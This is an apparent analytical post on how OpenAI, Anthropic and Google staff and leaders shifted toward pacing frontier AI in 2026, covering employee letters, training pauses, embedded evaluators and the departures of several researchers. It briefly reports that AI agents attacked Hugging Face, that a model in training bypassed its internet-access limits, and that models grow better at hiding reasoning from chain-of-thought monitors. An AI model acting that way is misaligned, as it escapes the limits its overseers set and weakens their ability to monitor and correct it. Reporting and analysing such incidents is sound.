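In June Anthropic pledged to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post by a critic of the company, called this "a pledge that never has to be kept".

Days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' July attack on Hugging Face, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI might soon automate AI research, and that its abilities could then grow faster than people's capacity to understand or control it. They said every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

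The staff did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi praised them for separating preparing to slow down from actually doing it, because people could then sign the letter without agreeing on how serious the danger was or whether it was time to act.

Some signatories had serious doubts, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. Shantanu Jain of OpenAI was more worried about having no way to slow down. He wrote that companies and countries have an interest in pushing "the accelerator all the way down" even if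 that is bad for humanity, as quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms*.

People who had defended Anthropic's new policy in February did not have to change their minds to sign a later letter asking for a way to slow down together. Jared Kaplan, who signed it, had told TIME that stopping training would not help anyone while competitors blazed ahead. Slowing down together would solve that problem because competitors would slow down too.

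OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, also reported that Altman had said in a podcast that day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society enough time to "harden around these new capability levels". In 2023 he had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from society's need for time to adapt, arguing that OpenAI should release models early and often.

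### Why OpenAI slowed down

In August, before its leaders had made a general case for slowing down, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models it meant to release and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) attributes this to the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity.

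OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) had already stated that a model at that level needs safeguards during development as well as before release. The August pause partly followed a rule OpenAI had written 16 months earlier, so it is only modest evidence of a change of mind about speed. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework by then, and said its stricter measures were not solely a response to the attack, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

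Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had signed the July letter, gave the most detailed technical reason for slowing down. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he wrote that researchers have no satisfactory theory of how a model will apply its training to new situations, so they have to check its behaviour by experiment. OpenAI's main method is to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI rewards the model for results and tries not to reward or penalise the reasoning, so the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad plan there.

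Pachocki reported that this method was becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which OpenAI often has to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing any of it down. He concluded that no lab could go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

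OpenAI's main safety tool works less well on current models than it did on earlier ones. That specific problem is a better reason for changing course than a general sense that AI has become more powerful. Outsiders have to trust OpenAI's own evaluations of how much worse the tool has become, but the company has no obvious commercial reason to admit the problem.

Pachocki also said the best argument he knew for continuing quickly was that people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend against dangerous AI. He warned against letting this become "an excuse for recklessness". But he wrote that OpenAI was directing its research toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier. OpenAI also called for limits on this process. In another September post, quoted in BusinessToday's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks,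 urges to set global rules*, it said nobody should pursue a fully autonomous version "unless and until it can be done safely".

Two weeks after Pachocki's essay, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days because a model in training had bypassed its limits on internet access, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reported. This pause, like the one in August, followed a failure, the pattern David Robinson complained about when he left the company.

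### Was there nothing to do with the time in 2023?

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his view of slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which showed him what a group of misaligned agents might do if it were more capable. He feared that within six to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

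He also wrote that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because the question was always "what would you do with the extra time?" He argued that models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people significantly, so studying their alignment problems would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology.

His and others' statements at the time only partly support this account. In March 2023 Anthropic argued that a safety lab needs frontier models because researchers can't study some dangers and safety methods on weak ones. This implies that researchers would learn less from a pause while models were weak, but Anthropic did not present it as an objection to a pause. That summer Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he hoped labs and governments might decide to build more slowly, and that Anthropic would support this. He evidently thought then that extra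 time could be useful.

Altman gave the Senate a different reason in May 2023, when he objected to a pause of fixed length.

Amodei's explanation also doesn't account for his position in January 2026, when he called substantial slowing untenable because the recipe for powerful AI was simple and "authoritarian countries would simply keep going". Models could already do a great deal by then, so there was plenty to study, and the next month Anthropic found it hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed its threshold for automating AI research. His change of view between January and September must therefore have come mostly from the two events he names, or from a new belief that labs and governments could coordinate.

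His point has some force as an argument about 2023. A year spent studying a model that cannot scheme probably teaches less about scheming than a year with one that can. But some useful work didn't depend on stronger models. Companies could have improved their security, and governments could have written laws and built the testing expertise that Amodei himself asked the Senate to fund. Even research on scheming had begun, with Evan Hubinger's work at Anthropic on a deliberately deceptive model.

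Amodei undercuts his own argument when he adds that more time for public deliberation is "surely a good thing", because that was equally true in 2023. His argument could also justify waiting forever, because next year's models will always be more informative than this year's. His case that the right moment is now depends on his warning about the next six to 12 months, a forecast other people may not share.

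### What the labs would do alone

Amodei's September plan had three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
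3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first, which doesn't slow anything down by itself. Amodei included it because nobody can trust a promise to go slowly unless they can check it.

In November Amodei proposed five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to keep AI from entirely taking over its own improvement, and would pace progress at the frontier as a whole. This time Anthropic also slowed down somewhat on its own.

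| Lab | What it would do alone | What it made dependent on others |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Admit embedded evaluators; start its next pretraining run at least six weeks late; wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to make later ones more capable | Industry limits on the rate of progress; a legal wait of 60 to 90 days; coordination with China |
| OpenAI | Train frontier models without live internet access; require a safety review between stages; withhold further scaling "as needed" | Limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence; shared safeguards at each capability threshold |

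(The details of Anthropic's waiting periods come from Tech Trenches.)

Anthropic's six-week delay is about 12% of a year, which is short compared with the time Amodei said he wanted. If every 14-day wait delayed the next model by its full length, gaining a year would take 26 successive models. Waits of 60 to 90 days would gain a year in four to six models, so most of the slowing in his plan depends on Congress.

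The delay is also hard to check. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. In a stock market filing on 26 October, before listing its shares in November, Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month. Tech Trenches complained that the company presented the same fact first as a business risk and later as safety leadership. But it accepted that something had probably been delayed, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk.

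In February, Anthropic argued that a company that stops alone lets the least careful developers set the pace. It has now shown that it will accept a short delay alone, so the argument was at most a reason against long pauses. A lab can lose six weeks and still compete. Anthropic said it decided on the delay independently of any security incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

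OpenAI did not want to lose as much again as it had in its September pause. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman wrote that the pause had come "at a real competitive cost", and that they had decided to pause without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards. They wanted shared rules so that a careful company would not fall behind.

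They also wrote that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and called this a commitment. They didn't say what would count as surrendering control or who would decide. Pachocki's promise to withhold scaling "as needed" is vague in the same way. Anthropic's abandoned 2023 policy was much more specific, since it named the tests that would trigger a pause.

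The shared thresholds need a measure of capability, and OpenAI proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other evaluations. The idea built on an essay that Pachocki published on 22 November, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). He acknowledged that perplexity figures are hard to compare between labs and don't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, InfoCom reported. Reasoning is behind much of the recent progress that worries him, so a limit based mainly on perplexity could miss much of the danger. OpenAI published its own figures over time despite their commercial sensitivity, but outsiders cannot verify them.

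### Do OpenAI's evaluators meet Altman's pledge?

Altman answered Amodei's first essay the day it appeared, writing, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (quoted in Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*). He also pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's promise on evaluators.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that they would get "deep access", including source code, training data, unfinished versions of models and conversations with researchers. Apollo Research would look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers. METR would study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce would examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire would study models' internal workings, mainly to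 help OpenAI's own researchers.

thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought the arrangement fell well short of the pledge. Apollo's team of six would stay for four months, and Transluce's first engagement would last six weeks. Evaluators would not have access to Slack, where staff talk to one another. Apollo could not publish what it learned from employees unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently. None of the four would do the job that Amodei had put first, which was to check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments.

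Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, reportedly for sharing information improperly during outside safety work, also considered the plan a retreat. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" He said Altman had already promised the access in public, and nobody had a good answer. The three have a grievance, but they also knew how OpenAI handled outside safety work.

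OpenAI can reasonably defend the agreements as a start. It called them a first phase, said it had developed the rules with input from the evaluators, and noted that the field had no standard for such evaluations. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but it may not ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can also say publicly when OpenAI declines to confirm something. And companies have legitimate secrets to protect.

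But the agreements do not fulfil Altman's pledge. OpenAI linked them to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that calls for independent assessments, and did not mention the pledge. In a footnote, it conceded that METR's alignment assessment was narrower than METR had proposed. If later phases include lasting access and checks on OpenAI's own conduct, Altman will have kept his pledge, though late. The same standard applies to Anthropic, which Zvi also faults over access.

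### Is this still iterative deployment?

Neither Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* nor Altman and Brockman's November post uses the phrase "iterative deployment". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company was "pacing the development and release of our models", and gives the pauses and the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra as examples.

OpenAI still releases models in steps, from research to use by employees and then to outside users, with a safety review before each step. But its justification for this approach has changed. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that deployment aids safety because the company learns from real use. In November 2026 it required stronger evidence of safety before a model could advance, and accepted that this would slow its releases. Staff now get much of that evidence inside the lab, for instance by having teams of their strongest models try to break out of a sealed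 environment.

This answers part of Nate Soares's criticism from 2023, when he told Altman that a lab can learn from a model without releasing it. It also allows for the harm a model can do before any release, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. OpenAI still defends deployment on safety grounds, but Pachocki's version of the argument is mainly that other people need strong AI to defend themselves. That is a much stronger reason to give a model to people who secure important systems than to give it to everyone.

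### Who called for slowing down first?

The dates don't clearly show that staff at any of the three labs publicly called for a slowdown while their company resisted, and that the company then gave in and moved its official framing toward theirs.

OpenAI endorsed the employees' letter almost as soon as it appeared, and Altman spoke of pacing the same day. Pachocki argued for voluntary slowdowns in September, more than two months before OpenAI described its own policy as pacing. He probably influenced that policy, which shares his emphasis on monitoring. But he is the chief scientist, and OpenAI published his essay on its own website, so this is a case of one leader moving ahead of the company's formal policy.

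Ordinary staff seem to have worried for longer. After Pachocki's essay, an OpenAI employee who posts as vie wrote that there had been no shortage of this attitude throughout their time at the company, but that the company's public communications had not shown it enough. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described a debate inside OpenAI over how far and how fast to go. If vie is right, the company's public position moved toward a view that many employees already held, though one remark is not enough to establish how many.

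Anthropic made its conditional pledge in June, before the letter, and Amodei and four of his co-founders signed the letter. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, mentions that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September over fears of losing control of AI. By then, Anthropic's leaders had already publicly supported being able to slow down.

Google's position was less clear in July, when it did not immediately respond to CNN's request for comment. Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, and Jasjeet Sekhon, its chief strategy officer, both signed the letter. But Hassabis, their chief executive, had recently called for an international body to set standards for new models, and he supported Amodei's proposal in September, so his staff were not asking for something he opposed.

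Executives probably changed their positions the most. On 30 November, Altman wrote that limiting superintelligence was "not a natural position for me to be excited about" (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). In February 2023, he had suggested only that the leading labs might one day need an agreement to limit the growth of computing power.

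## Did individual positions move toward the official ones?

Of the lab employees considered here, Holden Karnofsky's public position moved most clearly toward his employer's official framing, though even he disagreed with part of it. The positions of seven other well-known current and former staff members did not move in a common direction. Ilya Sutskever came to support gradual release after leaving OpenAI, while Jan Leike and Shaya Zarkesh became more critical of the companies they had worked for.

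For people who left a lab, the useful comparison is between their positions and that lab's official ones. Several of the eight had also helped write the policy in question.

### Holden Karnofsky

Karnofsky (2023) wrote *We're Not Ready* 15 months before he joined Anthropic, when he worked at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. He wrote that if everyone shared his views, the world would pause all work on making general AI more capable. Regulation would enforce the pause, which would also cover work on better algorithms and on the chips most useful for large training runs. He thought the pause might have to last for decades. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI somewhere between 10% and 90% if people developed advanced AI soon and in the current way.

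He was less sure about an incomplete pause. He thought a US ban on larger training runs would probably be good if legislators passed it with broad public support, but bad if it relied on executive orders and the next administration was likely to cancel it. He supported responsible scaling policies as a compromise with people who were less worried than he was. If there was little political support for strict laws, he thought it would be "a major benefit for industry standards to include conditional pauses".

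Karnofsky already had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife, Daniela Amodei, when he took this position, and he disclosed it in the same post. One reader who largely agreed with him about the danger wondered how much this explained why he preferred scaling policies to an immediate pause.

Karnofsky became a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, in April 2024 (*Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, 2024). That September, he wrote in Carnegie's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) that a developer who couldn't put the necessary protections in place should not deploy "or even store" a dangerous model. He also described Anthropic's policy as a commitment to pause as needed. But he suggested that voluntary commitments could include an escape clause for a company whose less careful rival was close to building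 a more capable model. He was already advising Anthropic on its policy by then or was about to start, since he later dated this work to about a year after the company adopted the policy.

Three months later, Karnofsky (2024) argued in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* for releasing safety practices themselves early and iterating on them. This supports his 2026 claim that he had always expected the first scaling policy to change a great deal.

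By July 2025 he had worked at Anthropic for six months, and he told Wiblin that the company "should care a lot about winning the race". He remained afraid of the risks. He rated humanity's handling of AI close to zero out of ten, and gave roughly even odds that things would go well if people stayed this reckless. All else equal, he still wanted AI to advance more slowly. But he expected that if everyone who shared his fears avoided AI companies, progress would slow only slightly and people who cared less about the risks would be in charge of it.

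His view of how a worried person should act had changed. In 2023 he attributed the belief that bigger models help safety research to people who disagreed with him. In 2025 he said that some ways of reducing risk are open only to a competitive frontier company, which is very close to Anthropic's argument in *Core views*. His view may have begun to shift before he became an employee, since he was already advising the company.

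Anthropic moved toward his position on the pause commitment. He led the work on version 3.0 but didn't share Anthropic's official reason for it, which was the collective action problem. He had told Wiblin that the AI race is not a coordination problem at all, because many competitors don't believe in the risks and would be delighted if a careful company slowed down. He repeated this in his February 2026 post.

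If he was right, an agreement to slow down together would have been almost as hopeless as slowing down alone. By that autumn, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both endorsed pacing, at least in words. Their endorsements count against his view of the competitors, though he had written that their attitudes could change.

### Jack Clark

Clark is the hardest of the eight to classify because he has helped make policy at both OpenAI and Anthropic. In February 2019, as OpenAI's policy director, he publicly defended withholding the full GPT-2. Two years later he co-founded Anthropic, which now sells some of the most capable models.

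A company's decisions don't necessarily reflect one founder's opinions. Even if they did, the decisions here could be read equally well as a move from withholding models to releasing them or as a consistent preference for caution, since Anthropic held back its first Mythos-class models in 2026.

Clark's testimony to House committees in 2019 and 2025 doesn't settle whether his position moved toward Anthropic's, because the committees chose the subjects. Better evidence would be a statement he made before 2021, speaking for himself, about whether a company worried about AI should sell the most capable models it can build. Without such a statement, his agreement with Anthropic's framing in 2026 mostly reflects his role in creating it.

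### Three people who left OpenAI

Miles Brundage described coming round to a decision by his employer, OpenAI, though it concerned the company's structure and not its releases. When OpenAI set up a profit-making arm in 2019, he wrote that the news had worried him at first, because the company's non-profit status was part of what had attracted him. He said he had "since come around" because the details convinced him that OpenAI had taken many steps to protect its mission, and because it reassured him that so many colleagues had raised the same concern. This kind of change would count as convergence, but he announced the doubt and the change of mind together, so his own account is the only evidence that the doubt came first.

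Miles Brundage's position on releases barely changed between 2019, when he defended GPT-2's staged release, and 2022, when he helped write the case for learning from deployment. He left OpenAI in October 2024, after six years, as it disbanded the AGI readiness team he advised. He wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and added that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. His main complaint was that the limits on what its researchers could publish had "become too much", though he accepted that a company needs some.

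By the time of the 2025 dispute over GPT-2, OpenAI had changed how it framed the release, while Miles Brundage had kept his position. He disagreed with the company more on China. He warned in his farewell post that a zero-sum race between democracies and autocracies would encourage labs to cut corners on safety. Seven months later, Altman stressed winning that race in his Senate testimony.

Jan Leike signed the same 2022 post but criticized OpenAI much more harshly when he left in May 2024, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He and Sutskever had led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which aimed to work out within four years how to make superintelligent systems safe. OpenAI disbanded the team when they left. Fortune later reported that the team had never received the fifth of the company's computing power that OpenAI had promised.

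He was disputing OpenAI's description of itself, a clear move away from the official framing. He may not have changed his mind about releasing models, since the 2022 post already included a warning that safety would sometimes cost the company profits.

He then joined Anthropic, which suggests he still thought a safety researcher could do useful work at a company building frontier models. He also now has a competitor's policy to defend, so his comments about OpenAI since the move deserve a little less weight than if he had left the industry.

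Sutskever moved away from OpenAI's official position. He co-signed the GPT-2 post in 2019. In November 2023 he voted with OpenAI's board to dismiss Altman, then reversed himself under great pressure, and he formally left in May 2024. He then founded Safe Superintelligence, which announced that its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would do nothing else until then. This plan was close to the single large step that OpenAI had warned against for years.

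In November 2025 he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he now put more weight on deploying AI gradually and ahead of time than he had before. He argued that people need to see very powerful AI because they find it hard to imagine. He added that even a company going straight for superintelligence would release it in stages, and that the open question was what to release first.

This resembles Altman's 2023 argument about giving society time to adapt. It carries more weight coming from Sutskever, who had fallen out with Altman and no longer worked for him, but Sutskever's own company had investors who might well prefer some products before superintelligence. He also endorsed only the general idea of gradual release, which someone could accept while thinking OpenAI releases its models too quickly.

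### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 in a series of posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces the posts, in which he first charges that "neither company is acting responsibly".

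He criticised the two labs for different failings. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake. Anthropic's staff had, but they believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that a private company should not be launching from its Slack channels. He also wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private.

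Coxon thought the attack on Hugging Face had made agreements between American labs more likely, but he doubted that such agreements would prevent a global race. Preventing one might require a measure as drastic as a temporary ban on improving models.

He made the charge of irresponsibility more precise in a later interview with Axios. According to Mint, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he worried that it would as the pressure grew, because people in a race have to cut corners or skip steps in oversight. He also thought staff used an excessive fear of OpenAI and China to justify moving faster. So in his view, it was irresponsible to join the race at all. Someone who had been at the company for only four months can reasonably hold that view, but it isn't evidence of any particular lapse.

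He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he probably had no financial motive to praise or protect the company. His departure doesn't show whether his views had changed. He may have joined with the same fears, hoping that Anthropic would be the exception, or he may have developed them there.

Some of his demands were also closer to official opinion than the headlines suggested. OpenAI's chief scientist had just called for voluntary slowdowns and for binding rules on every company, as Fortune (2026) noted in its report on the resignation. Four days later, Amodei published his own case for pacing, though neither he nor the chief scientist called for a temporary ban.

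Evan Hubinger, who by then led alignment science at Anthropic, replied to Coxon publicly and agreed with him about what staff believe. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, an estimate that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also reported. NDTV quotes him as saying that Anthropic was trying its best, but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to have one. He thought current models posed little risk but was concerned about superintelligence produced by AI systems improving themselves. Anthropic had said this self-improvement was happening faster than it expected.

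It is remarkable for a senior employee to write this about his own company's central task. It is compatible with Amodei's statement two months later that AI can be built safely, since something may be possible before anyone knows how to do it. But someone who had read only Amodei's essays would probably have thought Anthropic was further along.

Hubinger had long been worried. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, posted as evhub (2023), he disclosed that he had helped draft Anthropic's policy and had earlier spent three years at Nate Soares's Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He wrote that campaigning for a pause was good but lacked a coherent policy proposal, and he presented scaling policies as a necessary first step. In the comments, he agreed that a moratorium or a licensing system would also be good, and described good scaling policies as an effective way to bring about a pause.

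His reasoning seems to have stayed the same while his hopes for regulation fell. A critic could object that he once called these policies "pauses done right", yet accepted version 3.0, which has very little pause in it, just when his employer did. But in 2023 he was talking about regulation, and once it looked unlikely, he told people to expect less from scaling policies, which would be an odd way to promote a new one.

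### Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh left Anthropic around the end of August 2026, shortly before Coxon. He had joined in October 2024, worked on training models to operate computers, and later led a team that built research infrastructure. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (published on 26 November and updated on 1 December), Zarkesh (2026) explains that he left partly because he was no longer confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better.

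He believes that Anthropic's founders sincerely wanted AGI in the hands of people who understood the risks, that the company recruits altruistic staff, and that Amodei cares immensely about the world. He joined largely for these reasons. But he argues that if you think Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, you have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes it harder to justify any safety measure that might put its lead at risk. He was disturbed by how strong the case for such a measure had to be before the company would accept it.

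Zarkesh thinks this explains how Anthropic's strategy changed. In his account, the company was at first unsure whether it should do capabilities research at all. Then it planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up. Eventually, people there came to think that pushing toward recursive self-improvement was desirable. He says safety policies weakened too, citing the end of Anthropic's commitment to pause unilaterally and its reversal of a decision to stop offering zero data retention, under which the company does not keep a customer's data.

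Amodei's early statements and the launch of Claude 3 fit the middle of this story fairly well. The last stage is harder to confirm, because in public Anthropic has mostly described self-improving AI as something the world needs to be able to slow down. Zarkesh worked there and may be describing what people believed inside the company, but outsiders have little evidence to check that account against.

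He also credits the company with setting precedents for safety and transparency, publishing useful research, working on regulation and warning people about the risks. He praises it for accepting embedded evaluators, delaying its next pretraining run and moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work.

Even so, he finds it hard to justify Anthropic's overall effect on the world. He thinks the company accelerated the race by pushing the frontier forward, pressuring OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improving AI, and helping Chinese developers, who could train their own models on the outputs of Anthropic's (a technique called distillation). He is more concerned that the company's "dogmatic and hawkish" attitude toward its competitors and China has made national and international cooperation harder.

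He thinks these two complaints are connected. Anthropic justifies leading partly by its distrust of everyone else who might lead. The more charitably its staff think of OpenAI, the harder it is to defend their own speed on safety grounds, so they have an incentive to keep thinking badly of OpenAI.

He says he felt this incentive himself. He had been proud of his work and found it deeply unsettling to think that it might have made the world worse. This became harder to dismiss as he saw competitors come to share many of Anthropic's concerns. He had begun to question the company while still working there among intelligent, well-meaning people who shared many of his biases. But he didn't "fully appreciate the extent of" his own motivated reasoning until he had left and had hundreds of conversations with journalists, people in AI safety and staff at other labs.

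He applies the point to the negotiations over pacing. He calls OpenAI's decision to publish its perplexity figures a "true olive branch", because labs guard such information closely and OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate. He doesn't think the measure is ideal, since perplexity is only a rough guide to how much harm a model could do and OpenAI may prefer it out of self-interest. But he expects that people could reasonably object to any measure, and he fears that Anthropic's staff will struggle to separate their objections from the company's interest in staying ahead.

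Coxon's account supports part of this diagnosis. Coxon had also described a company that raced because it trusted nobody else, and thought the company feared OpenAI and China too much. But Zarkesh published his letter 11 weeks after Coxon's posts and had presumably read them, so the two accounts may not be fully independent.

His theory also fits some people at Anthropic better than others. The founders distrusted OpenAI's leadership before Anthropic existed, so their distrust cannot have begun as an excuse for Anthropic's speed, though it could have lasted longer than the evidence justified. The theory is more plausible for someone hired in 2024, who may have known OpenAI mainly through what colleagues said.

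### Results

| Person | Earlier position | Later position | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holden Karnofsky | Would pause AI worldwide if it were up to him (2023) | Anthropic should care about winning the race (2025); it should not promise to pause alone (2026) | Toward Anthropic's framing |
| Jack Clark | Defended withholding GPT-2 (2019) | Co-founder of a company that sells frontier models (2026) | Unclear |
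| Evan Hubinger | Scaling policies are a first step toward regulation (2023) | Expect less from them without regulation; no plan yet for superintelligence (2026) | Unchanged |
| Miles Brundage | Release in steps and learn from each (2019 and 2022) | The GPT-2 release already followed that approach (2025) | Unchanged |
| Jan Leike | Signed OpenAI's case for learning from deployment (2022) | Products had come before safety (2024) | Away from OpenAI's framing |
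| Ilya Sutskever | Build superintelligence before releasing anything (2024) | More weight on gradual deployment (2025) | Toward OpenAI's framing, after leaving |
| Jacob Coxon | No public statement | Both labs are gambling with people's lives (2026) | Unclear |
| Shaya Zarkesh | Joined because he believed in Anthropic's premise (2024, as he recalled in 2026) | Doubts that Anthropic has been good for the world (2026) | Away from Anthropic's framing |

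The two men who moved toward an official framing, Karnofsky and Sutskever, changed their minds about what a lab should do, but they did not come to think that AI was safer. Karnofsky remained about as frightened as before, and Sutskever wanted people to see powerful AI early because he expected it to change so much.

### The limits of eight cases

These eight people are unusual because the public heard from them. Coxon's posts drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint. A researcher who quietly changed their mind in either direction and kept working would have gone unnoticed. Some resignations are also too vague to classify. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, left early in 2026 with a letter warning that the world was "in peril", but Landymore found it "painfully devoid of specifics".

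Departures can also make a company's staff look more persuaded than they are. Suppose half of 200 employees support a release policy and half oppose it. If 5% of the supporters and 20% of the opponents leave each year, and the company hires nobody, about 86 supporters and 51 opponents remain after three years. Support has risen from 50% to about 63% without anyone changing their mind.

The numbers are invented, but actual turnover at OpenAI was high. Four papers that Brundage co-wrote in 2019 and 2020 list 29 authors who worked there at the time, though some people may appear twice. Only five were still there when he left. In August 2024 Fortune reported that more than half of the staff working on AGI safety had left within a few months. Someone who joined that autumn would have met a much more agreeable group than someone who joined in 2020, and might have concluded that the old arguments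 were over.

People who leave may reinterpret their past. Zarkesh was writing in 2026 about what he believed in 2024, and by then he had reason to see his former self as biased. He could have absorbed the opinions of his new acquaintances at other labs, in AI safety and in the media as easily as he absorbed Anthropic's. A statement he made in 2025 would be better evidence of what he thought then than the letter is.

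Former employees have not always been free to speak either. From at least 2019 until May 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. The public learned of this only after Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and disclosed details to a journalist. People who left OpenAI in those years and said nothing may have agreed with the company, or they may have kept quiet to protect shares that made up most of their savings.

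Current staff have stronger reasons to be careful. Brundage found OpenAI's limits on publishing too tight even when he was a senior adviser. Coxon claims that executives are more frightened in private than in the press. If that is true, their published statements understate their disagreement with the official framing. Hubinger's reply shows that an Anthropic employee can say alarming things in public, at least if he is senior and the company's leaders have said similar things.

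Anthropic's official position also changed in 2026. Amodei rejected substantial slowing in January, but by July Anthropic had endorsed the employees' letter, as thezvi reports. An employee who had favoured slowing down all along would have disagreed with the company at the start of the year and agreed with it by the autumn, without changing their own view.

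## Does defending a policy in public change the defender's mind?

Defending a policy in public may change the defender's mind a little, but no case from the three labs shows this clearly, and several people gave up positions they had defended in public for years. An employee who came to believe a position by arguing for it will sound much like one who agreed with the company before joining, learned from new evidence, wants to protect their shares, or isn't free to disagree. Agreement among a company's staff can also grow just because the people who disagreed have left.

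### What the experiments found

Psychologists have tested related ideas with induced-compliance experiments, in which they get people to argue for something they oppose and then ask what they think of it. According to the theory of cognitive dissonance, contradicting yourself is uncomfortable, and people who freely chose to do it will change their view to ease the discomfort. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) tested this with 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*. At most laboratories, students had up to five minutes to write arguments for raising tuition fees at their own university. Experimenters reminded some of them that they could refuse and told others to begin. A comparison group wrote about other policies. On a scale from 1 to 9, students with a choice rated the fee increase 2.60 on average and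 those without one 2.66, so choice made no detectable difference. The comparison group rated it 2.14. Arguing for higher fees apparently made students a little less hostile to them, though they remained firmly opposed. Vaidis and colleagues named self-persuasion as one plausible reason. Students who argued for the increase also felt more conflicted, as dissonance theory predicts. However, the most uncomfortable students ended up less favourable to the increase, which the theory does not easily explain.

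The experiment is weak evidence about how defending a release policy for years affects a researcher. The students spent five minutes on a view most of them didn't hold and gave their ratings immediately, so the experiment can't show whether the effect lasted. Repetition might strengthen the effect, or it might wear off between interviews. A lab employee also has to answer critics, and so hears the best arguments on the other side.

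Most lab staff also defend a policy they already favour to some degree. Vaidis and colleagues avoided having their comparison group argue for its own opinion, because doing so may strengthen that opinion. If so, years of advocacy would more often strengthen staff members' existing views than change them.

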